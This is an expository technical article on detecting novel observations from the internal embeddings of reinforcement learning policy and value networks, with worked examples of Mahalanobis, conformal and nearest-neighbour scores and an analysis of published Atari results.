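# Novelty detection from the internal features of trained policy and value networks

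## What does it mean to look for novelty inside a trained agent's network?

Novelty detection means deciding whether a new input differs from the data a system was trained on. For a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, the inputs are observations, such as camera images or lists of joint angles. The agent returns an action for any observation. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, describe the result as silent failure, in which the agent keeps issuing commands in a situation far from anything in training and gives no sign of uncertainty. A novelty detector runs beside the agent and computes a score for each observation, so that a person or a backup controller can take over when the score is high. Some detectors need a separate model to compute this score, while others use activations that the agent's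 own neural network already computes when choosing an action.

### From observation to embedding

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which may be zero. Training pushes the agent toward a high return, the sum of future rewards $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The policy network, or actor, computes this rule. The value network, or critic, estimates the expected return from a state, or from a particular action in that state (a Q-value). *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) groups algorithms into value-based methods, which learn Q-values, policy-based methods, which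 learn the policy directly, and actor-critic methods, which learn both a policy and a value function.

CoinRun, a simple platform game, is a convenient example. The player must dodge enemies, buzzsaws and lava to collect a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent on the game for about 2 billion time steps in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). The agent's input is a 64-by-64-pixel color image, or 12,288 numbers. Five convolutional layers, which respond to local visual patterns, feed a layer of 256 units, which feeds a layer of 512. A final layer turns those 512 activations into a value estimate and a score for each of nine actions. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value estimate amounts to a time-discounted probability of finishing the level.

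The 512 activations just before the output are the penultimate layer, and the vector they form for a given observation is its embedding. Write it $f(o)$. The network obtains the probability of action $c$ by taking a weighted sum of the embedding for each action and normalizing:

$$\pi(c \mid o) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f(o) + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'}^\top f(o) + b_{c'})}$$

The observation enters this formula only through $f(o)$, so two observations with the same embedding get the same action probabilities, however different they look on the screen.

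A detector can read another layer, and the choice matters. Hilton and colleagues found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies in the third of the five convolutional layers, but could not easily interpret the mixtures of features in later layers. The CoinRun agent uses a single stack of layers for policy and value, but many agents use separate networks, so there may also be a choice of network. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that when the networks are separate, the actor's features specialize in information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's in information about value and how the environment changes over time.

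### The common recipe

Most detectors of this kind work the same way. The engineer freezes the trained agent's weights, runs it in the training environment and records the embedding at every step. The detector then stores a summary of those embeddings. Once the agent is deployed, the detector compares each new embedding with the summary to compute a novelty score, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

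The methods differ mainly in how they summarize the training embeddings. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) stores a mean and a covariance matrix for the embeddings that led to each action. It scores a new state by its distance from the closest of these clusters, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. A nearest-neighbor detector stores the training embeddings directly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trains a small extra network, Deep SVDD, that maps normal embeddings close to a fixed center. Detectors based on uncertainty are an exception because they need no stored embeddings. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues,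 2019) takes the score from the uncertainty of the agent's value network.

The threshold usually comes from familiar data alone, because examples of future novelties aren't available. Trinh and colleagues use percentiles of the scores seen in training. Haider and colleagues use the 99th percentile on a validation set from the unaltered environment, so about 1% of familiar steps trigger an alarm. Some related work also learns from examples of failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal activations of robot policies too, but fits its alarm on episodes labelled as successes and failures. It is therefore a failure classifier rather than a novelty detector, although its threshold also comes from a tolerated rate of false alarms on successful runs.

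### Errors and AUROC

A false alarm is a high score on a familiar state, and a missed detection is a low score on a novel one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. A false alarm rate that looks small per step can be large per episode. If 1% of familiar steps triggered alarms independently, an episode of 200 steps would have about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Real alarms cluster, so the true figure is lower, but it is still high enough that designers work around the problem. Ahmed and colleagues wait until the score has stayed above the threshold for several frames in a row. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) add up scores over a sliding window.

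To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one; *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof. With ties counted as half,

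$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{novel}} > s_{\text{familiar}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{novel}} = s_{\text{familiar}})$$

Suppose three familiar states score 1, 2 and 4, and two novel states score 3 and 5. The novel state scores higher in five of the six pairs of one novel and one familiar state, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score familiar states as more novel than the novel ones.

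Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that an AUROC does not provide a rule for when to raise the alarm. A detector with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Haider and colleagues tested three detectors on altered versions of a robot task and got average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90, but with thresholds low enough to catch 95% of the novel steps, the detectors also flagged between 36% and 43% of the familiar steps. An AUROC also depends on which novel inputs the experimenter picked for the test.

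### Why read the agent's own features?

The most obvious reason to look for novelty inside the agent's network is that it takes little extra work. The agent already computes its embedding at every step, so a detector adds only a distance calculation or, with dropout, a few more passes through the same network. Nobody has to design and train a second model of the world. Römer and colleagues, who work with robot policies trained by imitation rather than reward, reuse the policy's frozen observation encoder in their detector and report that this lets them fit the detector on a small dataset.

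The more interesting reason is that raw pixels change in many ways that have no bearing on what the agent should do. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, for which traffic lights and pedestrians matter but the color of buildings and the type of roadside trees don't. A good representation for control keeps the relevant details and ignores the rest. If training produces something close to that, an odd embedding is more likely than an odd image to mean trouble. Römer and colleagues make this argument for working in the policy's embedding space.

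Researchers hope that a trained agent's internal features will help detect novelty, but there is some evidence against this. *ActProbe* (2026), a study of failure detection in robot policies, reports that internal features mix the appearance of a scene with the policy's behavior, which makes them hard for a small detector to use across tasks. A deeper worry is that the features may contain too little information, keeping only what was useful for earning reward in training. For example, if the coin in a game is always at the far right during training, the agent can reach it by running right, so training puts little pressure on the network to encode the coin's position. Trinh and colleagues came to suspect this had happened in an agent that ignored a coin placed elsewhere.

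The designer of the platform game might move the coin to the middle of the level, replace the background, or change how an enemy looks. Moving the coin is a task-relevant change because it alters which action is best. Replacing the background is a nuisance change because the best action and the reward stay the same. Changing an enemy's look can be either. Recoloring the enemy is a nuisance change, but a new sprite that marks an enemy with a longer reach is task-relevant because it changes when the player should jump. We call a change visible if it moves the embedding away from those recorded in training.

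| | Visible in the embedding | Invisible in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| **Task-relevant change** | The longer-reaching enemy produces unfamiliar activations. The alarm is useful. | The coin is in mid-level, but the activations look like those for ordinary ground. The detector misses it. |
| **Nuisance change** | A new background disturbs the activations. The alarm interrupts an agent that may be coping well. | A new background leaves the activations as they were. There is no alarm and no need for one. |

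The case for internal features rests on the bottom right cell. If a new background leaves the embedding unchanged, the agent acts as before, and since the best action has not changed either, its behavior is just as good. An unchanged embedding is harmful in the top right cell, where the agent also acts as before even though the best action is now different.

Backgrounds do sometimes activate task features. Hilton and colleagues found that a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the value estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to it as if it were a coin. This happened in an ordinary level, and an unfamiliar background could plausibly have a larger effect.

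The table also does not show that an embedding can move and still look familiar. Suppose a repainted enemy no longer activates the enemy features, so the embedding lands among those for empty ground. The player should still jump, so the repainting is only a nuisance change, but the agent walks into the enemy and the novelty score stays low. Hilton and colleagues deliberately created a similar blindness by editing the weights to remove the direction that responded to buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. A detector attached to a later layer of that edited network could not use the deleted direction either.

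### Rival definitions of novelty

Whether the alarm in the bottom left cell is an error depends on what "novel" means, and the literature has not settled on a definition. Some definitions are based on the input, so that a state is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it was unlikely in training. The strictest version that Haider and colleagues discuss treats everything the agent did not directly encounter as unknown. This supports strong safety guarantees but leaves no room for the agent to generalize. Looser versions are based on whether a state is similar enough to training states, so the result depends on how similarity is measured, for example by the distance between embeddings.

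Other definitions locate novelty in the environment. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies from semantic ones. Sensory anomalies, such as a smudge on a camera lens, alter what the agent observes but not the world's dynamics. Semantic anomalies, such as a change in gravity, alter the dynamics. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible sources of change more finely, into the starting states, the observations, the way the policy's actions are carried out, the dynamics and the reward. It also distinguishes the source of a change from its effects on the data, because the data can shift even when the environment hasn't changed.

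In a third view, novelty depends on the policy's competence. Zhang and colleagues define abnormal states as those beyond the scope of the policy, but in their tests they count noisy images, adversarially altered images and frames from other games as outliers, whether or not the agent would have failed on them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses task failure alone as the criterion, regardless of novelty. Römer and colleagues object that a pure novelty detector raises an alarm in any new situation, even one the policy can handle. Their system therefore raises an alarm only when both the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are highly uncertain.

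In the platform game, a situation can easily be novel under one of these definitions but not another. A rarely visited ledge is an unlikely input in an unchanged environment, and the agent may cross it without difficulty. Weakening gravity changes the environment, but the opening frame looks the same. The fully trained agent of Hilton and colleagues still failed about 1 level in 200, once because a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view. A detector that did not flag that state would be right if novelty means a changed environment, but wrong if it means a state where the policy fails.

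Haider and colleagues tested three novelty detectors on a policy that moves a simulated robot arm to carry a box to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 unaltered episodes. They then made five altered versions of the task, which used a larger box, a heavier box, a sphere, a box near the edge of the table, or a box that moves by itself. None of the detectors uses the policy's features. One searches for the nearest raw training states, and the other two predict the next states. Haider and colleagues calculated the AUROCs of about 0.90 by counting every step of an altered episode as novel.

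The researchers then set a harder test, whether an alarm came early enough to prevent a dangerous drop of the box. They replayed each episode that ended in such a drop, switching the policy off at earlier and earlier steps until they found the last one at which holding the arm still would have prevented it. The detectors raised an alarm in time in 52% to 65% of the preventable cases on average, with false-alarm rates of 81% to 85%. Some of the decline comes from having to commit to a threshold, and not from the change in what counts as a correct alarm. But the effect of that change is visible in the version with the box near the table's edge, where the policy still delivered the box in 89 of 100 episodes and the nearest-neighbor detector had a false-alarm rate of 86%. Most of those false alarms had correctly detected that the box was in an unusual place.

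## How does a Mahalanobis score on policy features work, and what did it catch on Atari?

Zhang and colleagues' detector uses only the policy's own features, unlike the detectors in the robot-arm test. They adapted a method that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image classifiers, because a policy with a fixed list of actions has the same form as a classifier. It takes in a frame and outputs a probability for each action. They trained their agents to play Atari video games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

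### From a frame to a score

The penultimate layer of the policy network produces an embedding of 512 activations for each frame. Zhang and colleagues record each embedding together with the action the policy took. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recorded embeddings vary most, and keep only each embedding's coordinates along the first 50. This saves computing time but has a drawback, discussed below.

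Next they sort the shortened embeddings by action. For each action $c$ with $N_c$ recorded frames, they compute a mean and a covariance matrix:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,a_i=c} f(o_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,a_i=c}\bigl(f(o_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(o_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

The covariance matrix records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and which coordinates rise and fall together. A new frame's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the closest of these clusters:

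$$M(o) = \min_c \,\bigl(f(o)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^\top \hat\Sigma_c^{-1} \bigl(f(o)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)$$

The score takes the minimum over all actions, so the closest cluster may not belong to the action the agent is about to take. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. For 50 dimensions and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 67.5.

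An example in two dimensions shows what the covariance does. Suppose the frames in which a game character ran right have mean $(0,0)$ and covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two coordinates usually rise and fall together, so the variance is 9 along the diagonal through $(1,1)$ and only 1 perpendicular to it. Frame A has the embedding $(4,4)$ and frame B has $(2,-2)$. In ordinary distance, A is 5.7 from the mean and B is 2.8. But A lies along the diagonal, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is $32/9$, or about 3.6, while B lies perpendicular to it and gets $8/1 = 8$. The 5% threshold for two dimensions is 5.99, so the detector flags only B, although A is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance.

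If we add a second action, jumping, with a cluster centered at $(8,-8)$ and a variance of 4 in every direction, B's squared distance from that cluster is $72/4 = 18$. Running is still the closest action, so B's score is still 8. If the jumping frames were more varied, with a variance of 25, the same distance would be $72/25$, or about 2.9, and B would no longer be flagged. So when the agent takes one action in many different situations, novel frames near another action's cluster can get low scores and go undetected. A full Gaussian density would penalize the wide cluster through the determinant of its covariance matrix, but the Mahalanobis score omits that term.

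### Why expect Gaussian clusters?

The case for summarizing each action by a mean and a covariance starts from the softmax formula for action probabilities. Assume that the embeddings for each action follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_c$, that all actions share one covariance $\Sigma$, and that the agent takes action $c$ a fraction $p_c$ of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action for an embedding $f$:

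$$P(c \mid f) \;\propto\; p_c \exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac12 (f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)\Bigr) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Bigl(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log p_c\Bigr)$$

Expanding the square produces a term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$, which is the same for every action and cancels. The rest is a softmax with weights $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance would therefore give a policy of exactly the form the network computes. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training may produce roughly Gaussian features.

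The implication doesn't hold in reverse, because a softmax layer accepts embeddings of any distribution, so its presence is weak evidence that they are Gaussian. Many networks also use rectified units, whose activations never fall below zero and so can't be exactly Gaussian. The argument also assumes that all actions share a covariance, but the method fits a separate $\Sigma_c$ for each action. The squared term then no longer cancels, and the action probabilities would depend on squares of the activations, which the last layer doesn't compute.

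Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption of a shared covariance because of work on image classifiers. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), Kamoi and Kobayashi call that assumption implausible and attribute the method's success to information in the features that is not useful for classification.

A policy network's embedding can hold a lot of information that doesn't affect its action probabilities. These probabilities depend only on differences between the actions' weighted sums of the embedding, so with four actions, as in Breakout, at most three directions in the 512-dimensional embedding affect them. A score built on 50 directions can therefore rise when the action probabilities haven't changed. This helps a detector catch unfamiliar input, but it also makes an unusual embedding weaker evidence that the policy will perform badly.

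Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as they kept more principal components, apart from a slight decline for noise and adversarial changes on Breakout with the robust version of the score. Principal component analysis first discards the directions in which training frames barely vary, but these directions are useful because even a small movement along them is unusual.

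There is no firm theoretical reason to expect Gaussian clusters, so the method depends on how well they fit in practice. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) include a Mahalanobis baseline computed on features of whole trajectories instead of policy embeddings. They note that it is sensitive to the covariance estimate and to the assumption that the data form an ellipsoid.

### The chi-squared threshold

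If the embeddings for one action really are Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, the distribution of their distances follows directly. Take the eigenvectors $u_k$ of $\Sigma$, which point along the axes of the cluster, and the variances $\lambda_k$ along them. Each rescaled coordinate

$$X_k = \lambda_k^{-1/2}\, u_k^\top (f-\mu)$$

is an independent standard normal variable, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares. By definition, a sum of 50 such squares has a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom. It averages 50 and exceeds 67.5 in 5% of cases.

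This much of the proof in the preprint is sound. Its last step asserts that the smallest distance over all actions is chi-squared too, and that is generally false. Write $d_{\text{own}}$ for a familiar frame's squared distance from the cluster of the action taken. The minimum can't exceed it, so for any threshold $t$

$$P(M > t) \;\le\; P(d_{\text{own}} > t)$$

If the clusters are far apart, the closest one is nearly always the frame's own and the difference is negligible. If all the clusters are identical, there is no difference. The claim fails when the clusters partly overlap. Take two actions whose embeddings are single numbers with variance 1 and means of $-1$ and $1$. The 5% threshold for one dimension is a squared distance of 3.84, or 1.96 standard deviations. A familiar value from the right-hand cluster should raise an alarm in either tail, but a value far to the left of its own mean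 lands near the other cluster and passes. Only the right tail still raises alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 2.5%. In this case the mistake makes the detector raise too few alarms, so it misses some novel frames that a correct threshold would catch.

Estimation error has the opposite effect, because the detector estimates each mean and covariance from a limited number of frames. If the data are Gaussian and an action has 200 independent recorded frames in 50 dimensions, a new frame of a familiar kind has an average squared distance of about 68 from its own cluster. That is above the threshold, so nearly half of such frames would raise false alarms unless they lay closer to another cluster. The effect almost vanishes with several thousand independent frames. But consecutive frames of a game look alike, so a recording of several thousand frames may carry only as much information as far fewer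 independent ones.

### A fit that resists outliers

The frames used to fit the detector may include abnormal ones. These outliers pull the mean toward themselves and inflate the covariance, which makes them look ordinary. *The Distribution of Robust Distances* (Hardin and Rocke, 2005) describes this problem, called masking, and the reverse problem, swamping, in which the distorted fit makes good points look like outliers. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the fitted frames lie together in a distant clump, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the clump's center can't exceed $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, however far away the clump is. At 10% contamination the limit is 9, far below the threshold of 67.5, although individual frames scatter around the center and can score higher. At 1% the limit is 99, which is above the threshold.

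Zhang and colleagues therefore also test a robust version, based on the minimum covariance determinant. For each action, the estimator looks for the subset of $h$ embeddings whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant:

$$J = \arg\min_{K:\,|K|=h} \det \hat\Sigma_K$$

The determinant measures the squared volume of the ellipsoid around the points, so $J$ is the most compact group of $h$ frames. The estimator computes the mean and covariance from that group alone, and the distance formula doesn't change. A smaller $h$ allows for more outliers but uses less of the good data.

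### Results on six Atari games

The preprint covers three games with nearly static backgrounds (Breakout, Asterix and Space Invaders) and three whose backgrounds change over time or differ dramatically (Enduro, Fishing Derby and Tutankham). In the main test, the fitting data contained no abnormal frames and the nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. Each test set held equal numbers of ordinary and abnormal frames.

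The abnormal frames were noisy images, adversarially altered images and frames from other Atari games. The adversarial alterations were small changes, computed using the network itself, that push the agent toward its least likely action.

The preprint reports accuracy, the share of frames that the detector labels correctly. On a balanced test set, with $D$ as the share of abnormal frames detected and $F$ as the false-alarm rate,

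$$A = \frac{D + (1 - F)}{2}$$

The accuracies below are averages of the preprint's results over the six games, with two test conditions per game for each kind of abnormal frame. A detector that never raises an alarm gets 50%.

| Score | Random noise | Adversarial changes | Other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 50.2% | 71.1% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary distance, each feature rescaled | 52.5% | 93.2% | 54.9% |
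| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 54.9% | 93.8% | 56.8% |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per action (plain) | 57.3% | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| Robust Mahalanobis, one covariance per action | 87.1% | 95.3% | 86.4% |

Using a separate covariance for each action instead of a shared one improves detection by about two points. The robust fit improves it by 27 to 30 points on noise and on other games, but not at all on adversarial changes. The averages are only a rough guide because the strength of the noise differs from game to game.

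Adversarial changes are easy to catch even when they are very small. On Breakout, the plain score reached 88.3% on adversarial changes with a strength of 0.001, but only 51.6% on random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. This is probably because the frame affects the agent's choice only through the embedding, so a change designed to alter the choice has to move the embedding. Random changes to many pixels can largely cancel out in the network. Zhang and colleagues did not test adversarial changes that were also designed to evade the detector, which would be harder to catch. They also did not report how well the agents played on the noisy frames in this test, so the agents may have been able to handle some of the frames the detector missed.

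The results for frames from other games vary much more.

| Agent's game | Source of novel frames | Plain score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 50.3% | 89.0% |
| Asterix | Breakout | 50.1% | 95.0% |
| Asterix | Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 51.1% | 80.5% |
| Space Invaders | Asterix | 50.5% | 97.4% |
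| Enduro | Fishing Derby | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | Tutankham | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| Fishing Derby | Enduro | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| Fishing Derby | Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Tutankham | Enduro | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Tutankham | Fishing Derby | 75.5% | 94.7% |

The plain score was close to chance in eight of the twelve pairings, even though a person could tell these games apart at a glance. For this kind of novelty, the robust score averaged about 90% on the games with changing backgrounds and 83% on those with static backgrounds, although Zhang and colleagues had expected the games with changing backgrounds to be harder.

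### The false alarms behind the accuracies

The robust score has an accuracy of exactly 95.9% in five of the six Enduro tests, covering strong noise, two strengths of adversarial change and two other games. It would be a strange coincidence for a detector to miss the same share of such different frames each time. The natural explanation is that it caught all of them and that the remaining errors were false alarms on ordinary Enduro frames. Setting $D = 1$ in the accuracy formula gives

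$$F = 2(1 - 0.959) = 8.2\%$$

This is one false alarm in every 12 ordinary frames, although the nominal rate was 5%. The plain score had the same nominal rate, but it reached 99.4% on adversarial changes in the same game, so its actual false-alarm rate can't have been above 1.2%.

The preprint's appendix repeats the tests at nominal false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. If the robust score again caught every strongly abnormal Enduro frame, its actual false-alarm rates were about 7% to 8%, 8% to 9% and 8% to 10%, so the nominal rate made little difference. Around 7% of ordinary Enduro frames seem to lie so far outside the compact cores of their clusters that even the strictest threshold flags them, a heavier tail than Gaussian clusters would have.

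Part of the excess may come from the chi-squared approximation. Zhang and colleagues cite Hardin and Rocke to support keeping the chi-squared threshold for robust distances. But Hardin and Rocke report that the approximation is poor even in quite large samples, and they propose a threshold based on the F distribution. The chi-squared threshold usually flags too many points. *Outlier Detection in the Multiple Cluster Setting* (2004) extends the F-based method to data with several clusters, which is closer to a policy with several actions.

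### Poor fit or overlapping features?

When the plain score misses a novel frame, the cause may be that the embedding lacks the information needed to detect it, or that the detector doesn't use the information the embedding contains. Comparing the two versions of the score helps show which, because in these tests both use the same policy features, reduced to 50 dimensions.

Rearranging the accuracy formula gives $D - F = 2A - 1$, where $D$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $A$ is the accuracy. For the Breakout agent with frames from Asterix, this difference was 81 percentage points with the robust score and less than one point with the plain score. The 81-point difference couldn't occur if the two games produced the same distribution of embeddings, so the plain score failed because of the fit or the threshold, not the features.

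It is harder to tell whether the fit or the threshold caused the failure. If ordinary frames scored about 30 and Asterix frames about 50, the plain score would separate them almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1, but accuracy would be 50% because no frame would reach the threshold of 67.5. The robust fit tends to raise the scores of ordinary and novel frames alike, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Based on the reported accuracies, the robust score's false-alarm rate on Breakout could be as high as 15%, while the appendix results put the plain score's rate at most at about 3%. An AUROC for each score, or a comparison at equal false-alarm rates, would show how much of the gain came from ranking the frames better.

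A poor fit could explain the pattern, even with clean data. Suppose that 80% of an action's embeddings vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 20%, from rarer situations, with a standard deviation of 10. A single Gaussian fitted to them has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so in one dimension it flags only values more than 8.9 from the mean. A robust fit that recovered just the dense core would flag anything more than 2 from the mean. It would catch a novel frame at 6, which the ordinary fit misses, but it would also flag about 21% of familiar frames, compared with 7% for the ordinary fit.

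Neither score worked on the Asterix agent with frames from Space Invaders. The robust score's accuracy was 46.4%, which means it flagged ordinary Asterix frames more often than Space Invaders frames, by 7.2 percentage points. Its accuracy on Breakout frames was 95.0%, so its false-alarm rate in that test was at most 10%. If the false-alarm rate was the same in both tests, the detector flagged at most 2.8% of the Space Invaders frames. The appendix gives accuracies of 46.0% to 46.6% across the three nominal rates, so a modest change of threshold would not have helped.

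Zhang and colleagues speculate that PPO learned less informative features on Asterix and Space Invaders because it plays those games less well than Breakout. Their evidence is two-dimensional plots of the embeddings made with t-SNE, a visualization method that distorts distances. Weak features can't fully explain the failure, which depends on both the agent and the novel input. The same Asterix agent's features supported 95.0% accuracy on Breakout frames, and the Space Invaders agent's supported 97.4% on Asterix frames.

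The most direct explanation is that the network maps Space Invaders frames to embeddings like those of Asterix frames, but the results don't prove this. The two games' embeddings may differ in some of the 462 dimensions that the detector discarded. Low scores can also occur when an action's training embeddings form two separate groups. Their mean then lies between the groups, so a novel frame whose embedding falls near the mean gets a low score even though it resembles no training frame.

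The other pairing in which both scores did badly, Fishing Derby with frames from Tutankham, is less clear. The robust score is 62.0% in the main results but 88.5% in the appendix, under nominally the same settings. Many other figures differ by only a few points between the two, so the 62.0% is poor evidence that the features overlap.

### Abnormal frames in the training data

Robust estimation is meant for contaminated data, so the appendix also reports results with 1% or 10% abnormal frames in the fitting data. The robust score holds up well against adversarial changes. It stays at 99.1% with 10% contamination for the smaller adversarial changes on Fishing Derby, while the plain score falls from 99.2% to 66.3%.

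However, contamination can sharply reduce accuracy on frames from other games. With 1% contamination, the robust score's accuracy drops from 87.9% to 48.3% on Asterix frames in Breakout, and from 94.7% to 45.1% on Breakout frames in Asterix. But the Tutankham agent's detector still exceeds 91% on both other games at 10% contamination.

Sorting the frames by action may cause the collapse. If the policy responds to nearly all the foreign frames with the same rarely used action, they could be the majority for that action even if they make up only 1% of all frames. For example, 100 foreign frames out of 10,000 could be grouped under an action that the agent took only 80 times in its own game. The most compact subset might then consist largely of foreign frames, and the detector would treat them as normal. Zhang and colleagues do not report contamination by action, so this explanation is a guess.

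They also used the detector while the agent was still learning, to remove corrupted data before it could affect the policy. This is harder because each update to the network also changes the embeddings. Training lasted about 10 million steps. The first half used clean observations and produced a starting policy and an initial detector. In the second half, the researchers corrupted the observations in four of the eight parallel copies of the game. A trajectory counted as abnormal if the detector flagged at least half of its states, and the agent learned only from the remaining trajectories.

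The detector re-estimated its means and covariances from a moving window of recent frames as the policy changed, but it updated the principal components only every few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a second detector to the states the first rejected. When the two gave a state different labels, the program picked one at random. On Breakout, the second detector clearly improved the plain Mahalanobis score but made little difference to the robust one.

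Removing the flagged trajectories reduced the damage from corrupted observations, but the ranking of the scores changed. Ordinary distance with rescaled features was now competitive with both per-action Mahalanobis scores and sometimes beat them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because covariance estimates are noisy while the policy is changing. The plain Mahalanobis score also beat the robust one in some cases, but the comparison was uneven because the robust score used 50 dimensions to save computing time and the others used all 512. These results are averages over three training runs. Better detection didn't reliably improve play, and a large gain in detection accuracy sometimes raised the game score only slightly.

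### Thresholds without the Gaussian assumption

All the Atari accuracies above come from the 2021 preprint. The journal version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), calls the framework MDX. It adds experiments on classical control tasks and autonomous driving, and a version of the detector whose threshold doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

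That version uses conformal inference, which replaces the chi-squared table with scores measured on familiar data. In the simplest form, the engineer sets aside $n$ familiar frames that played no part in fitting the detector and computes their scores. A new frame then gets a p-value:

$$p(o) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : M(o_i) \ge M(o)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector raises an alarm when $p(o)$ is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate. With 99 calibration frames and a rate of 5%, it raises an alarm only if at most four of them score at least as high as the new frame. This is like the percentile thresholds of Haider and colleagues, with a small correction that gives an exact guarantee. The guarantee holds even though the minimum over actions isn't chi-squared and the robust distances have heavy tails.

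*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, an introduction to the method with accompanying software, explains that the p-values are guaranteed to be valid if the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. But each frame of a game depends on the one before. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), which applies conformal methods to estimating a policy's return, lists this dependence among the main obstacles in reinforcement learning.

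One way to handle the dependence between frames is to calibrate on whole episodes. The engineer records the highest score in each of 19 familiar episodes and raises an alarm when any score in a new episode exceeds all 19. If the policy is frozen and the episodes start independently, a familiar episode has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however strongly its frames depend on each other. The drawback is a higher threshold, since a single odd moment in one familiar episode can set it.

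Calibration also doesn't help separate novel frames from familiar ones. If the Space Invaders frames still score lower than many ordinary Asterix frames, a detector with a perfectly calibrated false-alarm rate will keep missing them.

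## How do nearest-neighbor and one-class scores use the same features?

A nearest-neighbor detector uses the same embeddings but measures how far a new one lies from the closest stored ones. It can sometimes catch novel frames that the Mahalanobis score misses, such as those that fall between two groups of training embeddings for one action. Haider and colleagues applied it to raw states in the robot-arm test, and the same calculation works on an agent's internal features.

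### The distance to the k-th neighbor

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, worked out the usual version for image classifiers. The engineer runs the trained network on familiar inputs, scales each penultimate embedding to length 1 and stores it. A new observation's score is its distance from the $k$-th closest stored embedding, $z_{(k)}$:

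$$z(o) = \frac{f(o)}{\lVert f(o)\rVert}, \qquad r_k(o) = \lVert z(o) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass.

In a small example without scaling, each embedding is a single number. The stored values for one action are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 from one situation, and 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2 from another. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 5. A novel frame at 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, while a familiar frame at 0 has a squared distance of about 1, so the Gaussian ranks the novel frame as more familiar. With $k = 3$, the nearest-neighbor score is 4.9 for the novel frame and 0.1 for the familiar one.

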